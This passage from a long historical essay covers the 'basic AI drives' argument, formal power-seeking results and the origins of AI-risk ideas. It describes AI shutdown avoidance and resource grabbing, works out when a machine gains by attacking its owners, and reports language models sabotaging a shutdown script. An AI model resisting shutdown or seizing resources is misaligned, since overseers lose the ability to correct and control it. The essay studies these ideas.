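> 1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 6,513.

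Without the off switch, the system would play 10,000 games over ten years, compared with 6,513 with it. If its utility is the number of games it plays, it gains by avoiding shutdown whenever that means giving up fewer than about 3,487 games. It would give up three of its ten years to have the switch removed at the start, because it would still play 7,000 games.

The result depends on several assumptions. The machine counts only its own games, values a game in year ten as much as one in year one, never has enough of them, and gives no weight to its owners' wishes. It also knows about the switch and has a reliable way to disable it. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

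| Assumption | Value with the switch | Value without it | Gain from avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6,513 | 10,000 | 3,487 |
| Each year counts half as much as the one before | 1,818 | 1,998 | 180 |
| The machine values only its first 1,000 games | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| It values any machine's games, and its owners replace it with an equally good one | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

In the last case, the machine would even have a reason to let a better replacement take over. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger can pursue the goal unhindered. Omohundro's conclusion holds over a wide range of goals, but the strength of the reason varies greatly, and he gave no method for measuring it.

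### Acquiring resources and using them efficiently

All computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Having more of these helps with almost any goal, so a machine has a reason to acquire them. It can do so through exploration and trade or through theft, fraud and murder, and nothing in a simple utility function favours the peaceful methods. In Omohundro's 2013 account, the chess robot breaks into computers for processing power and robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. He also expected machines to expand into space early, because whoever arrives first can keep others out.

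The exceptions are goals that explicitly discourage acquiring resources, such as using as few as possible. Omohundro also thought that property law and human rights law direct people's acquisitiveness toward useful ends, though societies must keep checking that the laws work.

The drive to use resources efficiently seemed to him mostly beneficial. In his Stanford talk Omohundro derived a "resource balance principle" for it. Suppose two programs share an amount of memory S, and the machine wants the lowest total running time. If T₁(s₁) and T₂(s₂) are the running times of programs that receive s₁ and s₂, with s₁ + s₂ = S, then at the best division

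> T₁′(s₁) = T₂′(s₂).

A machine should divide memory between two programs so that one more unit would speed up either program by the same amount. If an extra unit would save the first program five seconds and the second only two, the machine should move memory to the first until the savings are equal. Omohundro applied the same rule to hardware, to companies and to the sizes of the heart and lungs.

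Omohundro understated the harm that efficiency can do if a machine values only its own output. A factory that dumps its waste in a river is efficient in this sense. He did recognize the general problem, and wanted social structures that make each agent bear the cost of the harm it does to others. He also called for a science of "utility engineering" and a "universal constitution" setting out the basic rights of individuals among many kinds of intelligent entities.

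### What was new in 2008

Earlier writers had described nearly every drive on Omohundro's list. Good had covered self-improvement and avoiding shutdown by 1970, and Fredkin had extended the point about shutdown to machines with any motives. In his 1984 afterword, Minsky warned of machines that put their own goals first, but he did not name any subgoals that machines with different goals would share.

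Yudkowsky came closer to Omohundro's derivation in December 2002, when he argued against Hibbard that a self-modifying machine would protect its present goals. That argument is general, and it is the core of Omohundro's third drive. Bostrom made a similar point in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2003 essay that also describes the paperclip machine. He wrote that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would not deliberately abandon it.

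Omohundro was therefore not the first to propose the separate ideas. His contribution was to derive them all from one small set of premises and to say where each inference fails. The paperclip and Riemann hypothesis examples each concern a machine with one odd goal, but Omohundro's argument implies that other goals would not be safer by default. It also implies that a machine with no concern for itself may still behave selfishly if its survival is useful for something else. This answers a point on which Hibbard and Yudkowsky had agreed in 2001, that evolution made people selfish but machines need not be.

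Omohundro thanked both Yudkowsky and Shulman in the paper, so the dates alone don't show how independent he was. Four years later, Bostrom (2012) gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe that thesis as a refinement of Omohundro's drives.

### Ethics, cooperation and the scope of the argument

Armstrong and his colleagues distinguished a weak version of Omohundro's thesis, that a machine of ordinary design could develop the drives, from a strong version, that it very probably would. They considered the weak version nearly certain, because acting on each drive leaves the machine better able to reach its goal. The strong version needs further assumptions, for example that the machine's goals are fairly simple and that it will gather resources in ways that hurt people.

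They used human beings as a test. If a machine could have any motive that a person has, people should show the same drives, yet many turn down careers that would give them power or don't try to become more rational. The test is not decisive, because people can't rewrite their own brains, and someone who gives up a career for leisure may value leisure more. But it shows that "almost any goal" has to cover goals as mixed as ours, and nearly all of Omohundro's examples are systems that pursue a single goal.

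In 2008 Mark Waser argued the opposite of Omohundro's conclusion. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he held that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, because cooperation and trade are also useful for nearly every goal. In 2007 Josh Hall had made a related argument from the gains of trade. Waser and Hall are right that cooperation belongs on the list of shared subgoals, but this gives a machine a reason to cooperate only while doing so serves its goals better than taking what it needs. Omohundro had said much the same about weak and strong machines, so the disagreement is largely about whether any machine will become strong enough not to need partners.

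Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined machines that might defeat humanity but can't be sure of it. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds. The machine has a reason to attack only if

> *p* × U(success) + (1 − *p*) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Suppose the chess machine can try to disable its switch at the start, and its owners will scrap it at once if they catch it. Success would give it 10,000 games, failure none, and cooperation an average of 6,513, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 65%. If the owners reduce the yearly chance of shutdown from 10% to 2%, cooperation is worth about 9,146 games and the threshold rises to 91%. Shulman proposed deliberately making cooperation more attractive to machines. If people can't make machines reliably safe, they might build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and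 credibly commit to treating cooperative machines well.

This is the most useful of the objections because it uses Omohundro's method to reach a less alarming conclusion about moderately powerful machines. It is less reassuring as *p* approaches 1. It also requires the machine to believe the promise and people to keep it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) criticizes Omohundro's choice of example, objecting that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. Such a program has no representation of its power supply or of the people near it, so it can't make plans about either. This is correct however well the program plays. For the drives to arise, Omohundro's robot has to be able to reason about the world outside the board. His claim that they appear in sufficiently powerful systems of any design is therefore too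 broad if "powerful" only means good at the task.

### Formal models

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test the argument about resources. The model's universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state, and the agent chooses an action in every region at every step. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and the agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest utility. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

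They define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action that uses some resources for a time but gives them all back and produces something extra. An example is building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent has resources to spare, it can take a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to without doing worse anywhere else. It does strictly better if the extra resources make possible a more valuable strategy in another region. So the agent's indifference to the region where people live doesn't protect them, because the agent has a reason to rearrange that region whenever the extra resources are useful elsewhere.

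In the model, the agent also prefers trade only as long as it gains more that way than by force. But it knows exactly what each action will do and finds the best strategy without effort. A machine that isn't sure of winning would have to weigh the chance of failure, which Shulman emphasized, against what it could gain by force.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what share of all possible goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten states gets a random reward, the shutdown state has the highest reward in only 10% of cases, and the best policy in the other 90% is to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved that in a large class of environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options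 open.

The word "most" in the theorem refers to possible goals, and engineers don't pick goals at random. A company that trains a machine to accept shutdown is trying to find one of the exceptions. The theorem suggests that the company has to do this deliberately, but it doesn't show how hard it is to succeed.

Philosophers have since questioned how much such results establish. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. It finds that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. Gallow did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. One could reply that an agent has no later choices once it is off, so a bias towards having more choices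 is often a bias towards survival. David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* raises five challenges to the leading theorems. The theorems do not show that an agent that prefers more options would take control of humanity.

### Tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could test the shutdown argument on real systems. Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that the computer would shut down if it asked for another problem. The model could run commands, so it could disable the shutdown script. In early runs OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 attempts, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, the group's later paper, covers more models and wordings and reports rates as high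 as 97%.

The rate varied greatly depending on how clearly the instructions asked the model to allow shutdown and whether they suggested that its survival was at stake.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less worrying interpretation. The instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it might not have been clear which came first. When the two researchers stated that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting. Palisade replied that some other models continued to interfere even when explicitly told not to.

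Confusion about priorities explains part of the behaviour, but it is also close to what Omohundro predicted. He expected resistance from a machine whose goal is to finish a task and whose instructions give too little weight to everything else. The experiments don't show whether the models worked out that shutdown would prevent them from finishing or had merely learned in training to push past obstacles. A sharper test would vary the amount of unfinished work, because on Omohundro's account a model has more reason to interfere when it has more problems left, and no reason once it has finished.

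## Who had read or met whom

Omohundro gave the earliest known version of his argument at a conference run by the Singularity Institute, so he was in contact with one of the founding organizations by then. It is not settled how much that contact contributed, and the same question arises for de Garis, Hibbard and the earlier AI researchers. Part of the answer comes from dates, because an argument finished before a meeting cannot have come from that meeting.

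### Omohundro and the Singularity Institute

Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit on 9 September 2007, according to *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). The Singularity Institute convened the conference, its second annual summit, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets* (Bailey, 2007), a report for the magazine *Reason*. Three weeks later, in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007), Omohundro told readers of his website that he was on the institute's Advisory Board and that it was doing "important work". The institute interviewed him that October for 25 minutes about self-improving AI and its effects on society, according to *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009), a web page that collects several of his talks.

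All of this happened before 30 November 2007, when Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives*, in which he thanked Yudkowsky and Shulman. He may have joined the board because he already held these views, or formed some of them through contact with people at the institute.

A 2007 podcast is weak evidence that Omohundro worked alone, because he may have recorded it after he met the institute's people. Kurzweil Library's *Steve Omohundro* (2007), a notice from three days before the summit, describes the podcast, in which he said he was developing software that understands and improves itself. His example was Microsoft Windows, which crashes without any record of why, so a human engineer has to fix it. The notice also advertises his summit talk, and he recorded two podcasts in preparation for the conference, so this may be one of them.

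Omohundro's reasoning is better evidence. He began his Stanford talk of 24 October 2007 with software failures. An overflow error destroyed a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket 40 seconds after take-off, and a fault in monitoring software contributed to a blackout that affected 50 million people. He added that while he was helping to develop a programming language, fifteen researchers and graduate students examined about 30 lines of code over six months before anyone noticed a serious error. He said this convinced him that people should not be the ones to decide whether code is correct.

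Omohundro concluded that programs should write programs. A program that does this must make choices with incomplete knowledge, such as which algorithm will run fastest on data it has not yet seen. The standard theory of such choices is von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which led him to the drives. Yudkowsky had started from a different problem, how to give a machine benevolent goals that it would keep. The Stanford talk therefore supports placing Omohundro on the third step of the scale, for authors who had contact but reached the conclusion by another route.

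Omohundro's successive talks also show part of what the contact added. On 4 November 2007, at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he already listed four drives and said that a machine would protect its utility function "with its life". He mentioned one kind of exception, an obscure function that refers to itself. By 3 March 2008 he had three exceptions, and he credited Shulman with one of them, the machine that adopts a taste for revenge to deter attackers. He also said that comments from people in the room, particularly Shulman, had led to additions to the version of the paper on his website.

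Shulman's documented contribution therefore qualifies the drive to protect goals but does not supply any of the drives. However, his comments are the only contact that Omohundro described in detail. Yudkowsky had argued in December 2002 that a self-modifying machine would keep its present goals, and it is unclear from Omohundro's brief thanks to him whether Omohundro got that point from him. The drive to protect goals has a weaker claim to independence than the drive to acquire resources, although Omohundro's general method could have produced both.

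In the November talk, Omohundro also quoted Good's 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion, showed one of Kurzweil's charts of growing computer power, and took his estimates of future hardware from *Nanosystems*, a book by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler had endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, when he was chairman of the Foresight Institute. Even outside the Singularity Institute, Omohundro's circle included people who knew Good's argument and admired Yudkowsky's.

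Omohundro's work later influenced the Singularity Institute in turn. Shulman wrote a 2010 report on Omohundro's drives, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares, writing from the institute after it was renamed, used the drives as the starting point for their mathematical model.

### De Garis's reading and the extropians

De Garis wrote his first articles on artilects in 1989, before either founding organization existed. It is unclear how much he owed to earlier writers. In the philosophy article, he cited Donald Michie's 1974 book *On Machine Intelligence* and a 1987 paper by David Waltz, a computer scientist at Thinking Machines Corporation, to show that AI specialists were starting to take such machines seriously. He cited only one chapter of McCorduck's history of AI, "Forging the Gods".

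He wrote that disquiet was growing among "an increasing number" of AI researchers around the world, but cited only Waltz and himself. That is weak evidence of growing concern, though it does show that he didn't think he was alone.

De Garis's list of references includes neither Good nor Wiener. Yet the subtitle contains the phrase "ultra intelligent machine", and the abstract of his companion article in *AI Magazine* gives Good's term, "ultraintelligent machine", as another name for an artilect. De Garis may have read Good or picked up the term from one of the books he did list. Michie is a likely source, since he knew Good and his work well.

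De Garis compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom thought hard about the consequences when they first heard that the uranium atom could be split. He did not need an earlier writer on AI to give him this example of scientists building something terrible without discussing it, because anyone who had lived through the Cold War knew the story.

Members of the extropians mailing list, futurists who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, knew about de Garis three years before the Singularity Institute opened. On 28 August 1997 the cryptographer Hal Finney described de Garis's interview with the magazine *Wired* in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney 1997). He compared de Garis with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had also predicted that intelligent machines would leave for space. Moravec expected the machines to leave the Earth alone for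 some time while their skills matured, whereas de Garis expected a war. Finney also mentioned the "milli-brain" of a million artificial neurons that de Garis was building, and remarked that his machines had "a ways to go" before they took over.

Two years later, in September 1999, *Artilects & stuff* introduced a quotation from de Garis to the list with the words "Probably old hat to most". At least one member therefore thought that most of the others probably already knew about the artilect war.

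In these messages, people discuss de Garis, but nothing suggests that he was learning from them. They could not have influenced the first version of his main argument, which was eight years old when Finney wrote. It is quite possible that de Garis influenced Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because Muehlhauser traces ideas they later developed to the same list. If he did, his warning and the institute's would be similar partly because of what the founders had heard about him.

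### Memphis and Ben Goertzel

De Garis and Omohundro both presented papers at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle many kinds of task instead of one), held at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. The proceedings include de Garis's paper on the artilect war (pages 437–447) and Omohundro's on AI drives (pages 483–492). A reader of the proceedings might take the two warnings for separate discoveries that happened to appear together, or for the product of one circle.

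By the time of the Memphis conference, de Garis had been making his case for nineteen years. Omohundro had posted his paper three months before the conference and finished revising it on 25 January. Anything they said to each other in Memphis came too late to shape either argument.

De Garis and Omohundro did hear each other speak. De Garis asked the audience whether work should continue "full speed ahead" if artificial general intelligence were highly likely to cause human extinction. Omohundro told another audience later that month that he had expected no hands to go up and was shocked when about half the room raised theirs. He put the attendance at about 130 scientists and concluded that AI researchers needed to think much more about morality. Both men thought advanced machines could be deadly, but their documented contact shows that they disagreed, since Omohundro was appalled by a willingness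 to go ahead that de Garis partly shared.

Ben Goertzel, who edited the proceedings with Pei Wang and Stan Franklin, connects more of these people than anyone else. In 2001 he endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, whose opening pages quote him as calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky then wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as a chapter for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. In November 2008 Goertzel sat on a panel with Omohundro at a meeting in Mountain View, California.

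Goertzel's role explains why the authors turned up in the same places. It explains their agreement less fully, since both Memphis papers predate the conference. But an editor who admired Yudkowsky's work would have been likely to accept papers on its themes, so the two warnings in one volume partly reflect the editors' interests and aren't a random sample of what AI researchers were thinking in 2008.

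The Mountain View panel also included Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The textbook's third edition, which discusses Omohundro's paper, came out about a year later. Norvig could have found the paper in the published proceedings, but the panel also gave him a chance to hear about it directly from Omohundro.

### Hibbard's first exchange with Yudkowsky

Hibbard and Yudkowsky's earliest known exchange was in December 2002, when they argued on a mailing list about whether a machine could correct a mistaken idea of happiness. Hibbard had published his column 22 months earlier, in February 2001. On this evidence, the column belongs on the second step of the scale, which is for authors who wrote after the first of the two founding organizations opened but had no contact with either.

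Hibbard and Yudkowsky were in contact by December 2002 at the latest, but Hibbard could have read Yudkowsky earlier without writing to him. The institute had existed since 2000. The preface to *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, says that several earlier versions had circulated and that Yudkowsky based its list of frequently asked questions on what people had asked on mailing lists "over the years". Some of his ideas were therefore available before Hibbard's column went to press.

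The differences between the two plans are evidence that Hibbard did not take his from Yudkowsky. Hibbard proposed a fixed reward for human happiness, while Yudkowsky's design centered on the machine's ability to correct its makers' mistakes. If Hibbard had borrowed the plan, he would probably have kept this feature or explained why he was leaving it out. He explained his objections only in 2003, after the exchange.

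His work belongs on the third step from that critique onwards. He answered Yudkowsky by name, and his replies changed as the argument went on, but he continued to rely on reinforcement learning and legal regulation, neither of which came from the institute.

### Common sources of the earlier researchers

The founding organizations could not have influenced any of the warnings from 1972 to 1995, which predate them. But the warnings may have influenced each other considerably, and several share an identifiable source.

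Good's readership is the best documented, because Michie assigned Good's paper to the Serbelloni group in 1972. McCarthy attended that meeting, and Fredkin later replied to McCarthy. This connects Good to Fredkin through McCarthy, but only the first link involved reading, and McCarthy had already told Michie his views before the meeting.

Wiener's influence is harder to trace. Michie left him off the reading list. Minsky's warning about servants who misinterpret our goals closely resembles Wiener's, and both men worked at MIT, as did Fredkin. Minsky could have got the idea from Wiener or a colleague, or reached it independently, since stories about wishes that go wrong are much older than computers.

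Science fiction reached more of these authors than any technical paper did. De Garis, Weld and Etzioni, Hibbard, and Yudkowsky all discussed Asimov's laws of robotics, and Minsky used stories by Williamson and Clarke. The shared source explains why those who discussed Asimov all asked whether rules can keep a robot safe, but not why they answered differently. Weld and Etzioni tried to build such a rule into software, while de Garis and Hibbard rejected the laws for different reasons.

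Minsky wrote the afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names* in 1984. Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which relied heavily on Good, for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. A slightly changed version appeared that winter in the *Whole Earth Review*. By the early 1990s, readers could therefore find Good's idea of an intelligence explosion outside technical journals. The afterword proves that Minsky read Vinge's fiction, but not that Minsky's warning influenced Vinge's later essay.

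The Riemann hypothesis example shows how hard it can be to say who told whom. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit it to Minsky, citing a textbook dated 2010. But in June 2001 Yudkowsky had already described an AI that is asked to solve the problem and turns the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. He presented this as an objection a sceptic might raise to a proposed definition of friendliness. He had apparently heard the objection or expected to hear it, which suggests that the example was in circulation by then. Minsky may have invented it decades earlier and passed it on in conversation, but the earliest dated text is Yudkowsky's.

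### Grading the cases

The table applies the four-step scale to individual writings, from step 1 (written before the founding organizations existed) to step 4 (derived from their work).

| Writing | Step | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's meeting and poll, 1972–73 | 1 | He worked decades before either organization | He knew Good and assigned his paper, so this is not independent of Good |
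| Fredkin's remarks, 1979 | 1 | He answered McCarthy and Weizenbaum by name | He may also have known Good's or Wiener's work |
| Minsky's afterword, 1984 | 1 | He wrote it for Vinge's novel | He may have taken the point about goals from Wiener |
| De Garis's articles, 1989–90 | 1 | He cited Michie, Waltz and McCorduck | He used Good's term without citing Good |
| Weld and Etzioni's paper, 1994 | 1 | They started from Asimov's First Law | Their agents don't escape control, so they support only part of the argument |
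| Hibbard's column, February 2001 | 2 | His first known exchange with Yudkowsky came 22 months later | He may have read Yudkowsky's earlier writing |
| Hibbard's work from 2003 | 3 | He criticized the institute's design and kept his own framework | Some revisions may be due to Yudkowsky's objections |
| Omohundro's paper, 2007–08 | 3 | He sat on the institute's board, but argued from software and economics | The drive to protect goals may belong on step 4 |
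| Russell and Norvig's third edition, dated 2010 | 4 | They discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's papers | Their 1995 edition had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded |

De Garis's 2008 paper has no separate row because it repeats the core of an argument from step 1. It appeared in a volume edited by an admirer of Yudkowsky, which could have affected the argument's details but not its origin.

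Only one writing is on step 2, and it stays there only if no earlier contact between Hibbard and Yudkowsky is found. The grades on step 1 are the most secure because they rest on dates. They establish independence from the founding organizations, but not from I. J. Good.

### Why a missing link proves little

A single letter can prove that two people were in contact, but no collection of papers can rule it out, because most contact leaves no record. People talk at conferences, read things they don't cite, and hear an idea from someone who has forgotten where it came from.

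How much silence should count depends on how likely a trace would be. Suppose that before looking, the chance that an author had met the argument elsewhere is *c*, and that such contact would leave a surviving trace with probability *t*. If a search finds nothing, the chance of contact falls to

> *c* × (1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *c* × *t*).

Suppose that, before searching, we put the chance that one writer had read or met another at 50%. If such contact would leave a trace nine times in ten, finding none reduces that chance to about 9%. If it would leave a trace only one time in five, finding none reduces the chance to about 44%, so we learn almost nothing from the search.

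Hibbard could have read related work without leaving a record, since a magazine column has little room for references or acknowledgements, and reading a website leaves no message in an archive. His own account goes back to an AI course in 1969, four years after Good's paper, and finding out whether the course mentioned Good would require the lecturer's notes. A scholarly article should leave more evidence of what its author had read, but its reference list can still omit an influence. De Garis's article uses Good's term in its subtitle but doesn't include him in its references.

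Which contacts become known also depends on chance. Omohundro was surprised when he heard de Garis poll the Memphis audience, and this is on record only because he mentioned it in another talk that someone transcribed. The proceedings contain papers by both men but don't show that either had listened to the other.

Not every contact between authors led to borrowing. Omohundro's meeting with de Garis changed neither paper, and Shulman's comments added an exception to an argument that Omohundro had already presented in three public talks. Showing that an author borrowed an idea requires work from before the contact that lacks the idea and work from afterwards that contains it. Omohundro's talks allow that comparison for Shulman's influence on him but not for Yudkowsky's, because the earliest known version of the argument comes from the institute's own conference.

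## What repeated discovery can and cannot show

Suppose several people did reach the argument about AI risk without help from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or each other. For about a century, sociologists have treated multiple discovery, in which people separately reach the same finding or idea, as a sign of social causes. They argue that the state of knowledge produces the discovery and that it matters little who makes it. This is plausible for steamboats and electric railroads but less convincing for warnings about AI, because it is hard to tell whether two warnings are the same or how many people considered the question without giving one.

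### From multiples to social causes

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, relied largely on a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railroad wasn't inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

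The sociologist Robert Merton later gathered a larger collection, which the blog (Roughly) Daily puts at 261 cases. He went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton 1961) and hypothesized that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one author (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for instance, were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again.

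Several people often make the same discovery independently. This would be unlikely if each discovery depended on one exceptional mind, so the cause is probably something the discoverers share. Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

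The need for attention makes it harder to choose between changed conditions and policy entrepreneurs as explanations, because entrepreneurs try to supply attention. Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, retells an informal experiment by the psychologist Herbert Simon that shows how much attention can help. Over lunch, Simon described some data to eight colleagues who were good applied mathematicians and asked each for a smooth function that would fit. Five found one within minutes. Without knowing it, they had reproduced the formula for black-body radiation that earned Max Planck a Nobel Prize. They could do this because Simon had given them the question. Omohundro's argument about shutdown may be similar, since the answer isn't hard to find once somebody asks what a chess machine would do about its off switch.

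Gregor Mendel published the laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists took notice of them only in 1900, when three botanists rediscovered them within a few months of each other. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who held the social view in its strongest form, wrote that the laws "could have been discovered only then". The example is better evidence about when biologists would take up the laws than about when someone could formulate them.

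Merton was more careful than Kroeber. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well, and that historians usually don't know how many people worked on a problem without solving it. He also thought genius mattered, because although other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, it would have taken many of them. The drives in Omohundro's paper fit this description loosely, because Good, Fredkin and Yudkowsky had each described one or two of them before he derived them together. On Merton's view, a founder could be replaceable in the long run and still start the subject decades earlier.

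### Whether the discoveries are the same

In a 1959 essay, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn questioned whether people credited with famous simultaneous discoveries had really discovered the same thing. His example was the conservation of energy, which Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz all announced between 1842 and 1847. Kuhn found that they had started from different problems and said different things. Their statements look like a single discovery mainly to readers who know the later physics.

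The warnings about AI describe different problems. Wiener warned of a machine that carries out a badly worded order, and de Garis warned of one that drifts away from its instructions. A reader who knows the modern argument can find part of it in each warning, but solving one author's problem might not help with another's.

Describing earlier texts in later vocabulary makes them look more alike. In his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser finds "perverse instantiation" in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines obey an order to protect people by lobotomizing those who resist. He finds a "treacherous turn" in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which an intelligent computer worm fakes its death to gather strength in secret. Both terms come from Bostrom's book, which was not yet published when Muehlhauser wrote. The resemblance can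 still be real. Ryan's worm comes to seek survival and more resources, as Omohundro's machines do, though a novel about one worm gives no reason to expect this of other machines.

The number of discoverers depends on how broadly one defines the discovery. Many people have had the idea that machines may come to dominate humans, but Samuel Butler wrote about it in 1863, so advances in computing cannot explain where it came from. Advances in AI are a more plausible cause of the general argument that machines with different goals will share certain subgoals, but very few people made that argument.

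Mathematics has cleaner cases of independent discovery. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli and the Japanese mathematician Takakazu Seki both found the numbers now called the Bernoulli numbers. Their books appeared posthumously, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* reports a study's conclusion that the two discoveries were truly independent, and all the more striking because the numbers are so specific and did not follow from any general trend. Specific agreement is impressive when two people had no way of communicating, but it is a reason to suspect borrowing when they might have communicated. The example of an AI that consumes the planet to prove the Riemann hypothesis is so specific that Minsky and Yudkowsky are unlikely to have invented it separately.

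### Multiples by chance

Even when several people make exactly the same discovery, luck may explain it. Derek de Solla Price, another historian of science, compared discoveries to apples. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, some apples get two or three hands and many get none, although the apples are all alike.

When many people each have a small, separate chance of finding an idea, the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the probability that an idea has exactly *k* discoverers is

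> P(*k*) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

With an average of one discoverer per idea, 1,000 ideas divide up like this, with rounded figures:

| Discoverers per idea | Number of ideas | Number of discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 0 |
| One | 368 | 368 |
| Two | 184 | 368 |
| Three | 61 | 184 |
| Four or more | 19 | 80 |

Of the ideas, 632 have at least one discoverer and 264 have at least two. The chance that a discovered idea is a multiple is therefore 264 ÷ 632, or about 42%. For a randomly chosen discoverer among the 1,000, the chance that at least one other person found the same idea is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%.

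The percentages differ because an idea with three discoverers appears once in a list of ideas but three times in a list of discoverers. A historian who picks a known idea and asks whether it had more than one discoverer should use the 42%. The 63% applies if someone starts from Yudkowsky and asks whether anyone else would have reached the argument, since removing one discoverer in this model doesn't change the others' chances. Neither figure means that discovery is inevitable, because 368 of the 1,000 ideas have no discoverer.

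The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on real collections of multiples. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199* (Simonton), the summaries of his papers, that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per multiple, both in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1978 he concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail entirely, and that luck matters so much that the great-genius theory is no more tenable than social determinism. A year later he compared the explanations using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found that chance explained the multiples best, followed by the spirit of the times.

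Simonton's finding about failures depends on the fitted curve, because nobody can count ideas that nobody had. Changed conditions can also make a discovery much more likely while chance still determines who makes it and when. The model doesn't explain the average number of discoverers per idea, and better computers might raise it. With an average of 0.1, about 90% of ideas would have no discoverer, and 5% of discovered ideas would be multiples. With an average of 3, only 5% of ideas would have no discoverer, and 84% of discovered ideas would be multiples.

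Independent discovery is rarer than the famous lists suggest. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, notes that these lists prove only that several people can have the same idea, since nobody drew them from a full survey of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already anticipated their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project is about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein model before publication, found a rate of 2.9%. For American patents, the rate was about 0.02%, even counting every formal dispute over who was first. Clancy adds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big.

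From a rate of 2% to 3% a year, Clancy calculates a 54% to 67% chance that an idea its discoverer dropped would find no other author within 20 years. Wiener's article appeared 40 years before the Singularity Institute opened. At 2.5% a year, the chance of at least one rediscovery in that time is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. So some repetition of the argument before 2000 would be unsurprising even if conditions had not changed at all. (The calculation assumes a constant rate and authors who don't know the earlier work.)

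Clancy also describes periods when politics kept scientists apart. During the First World War, papers from the two sides grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed results that Americans did not find for decades. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help, and then learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. If discoveries were as inevitable as Kroeber thought, the separated groups should have kept finding the same things.

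If an idea has one discoverer on average, the chance that luck gives it six or more is only about 1 in 1,700. Six wholly separate formulations of the argument about AI would therefore suggest that its average was higher, although anyone who searches thousands of ideas for those with many discoverers will find a few that had them by chance. The inference also depends heavily on how separate the six formulations were.

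### Authors who share sources

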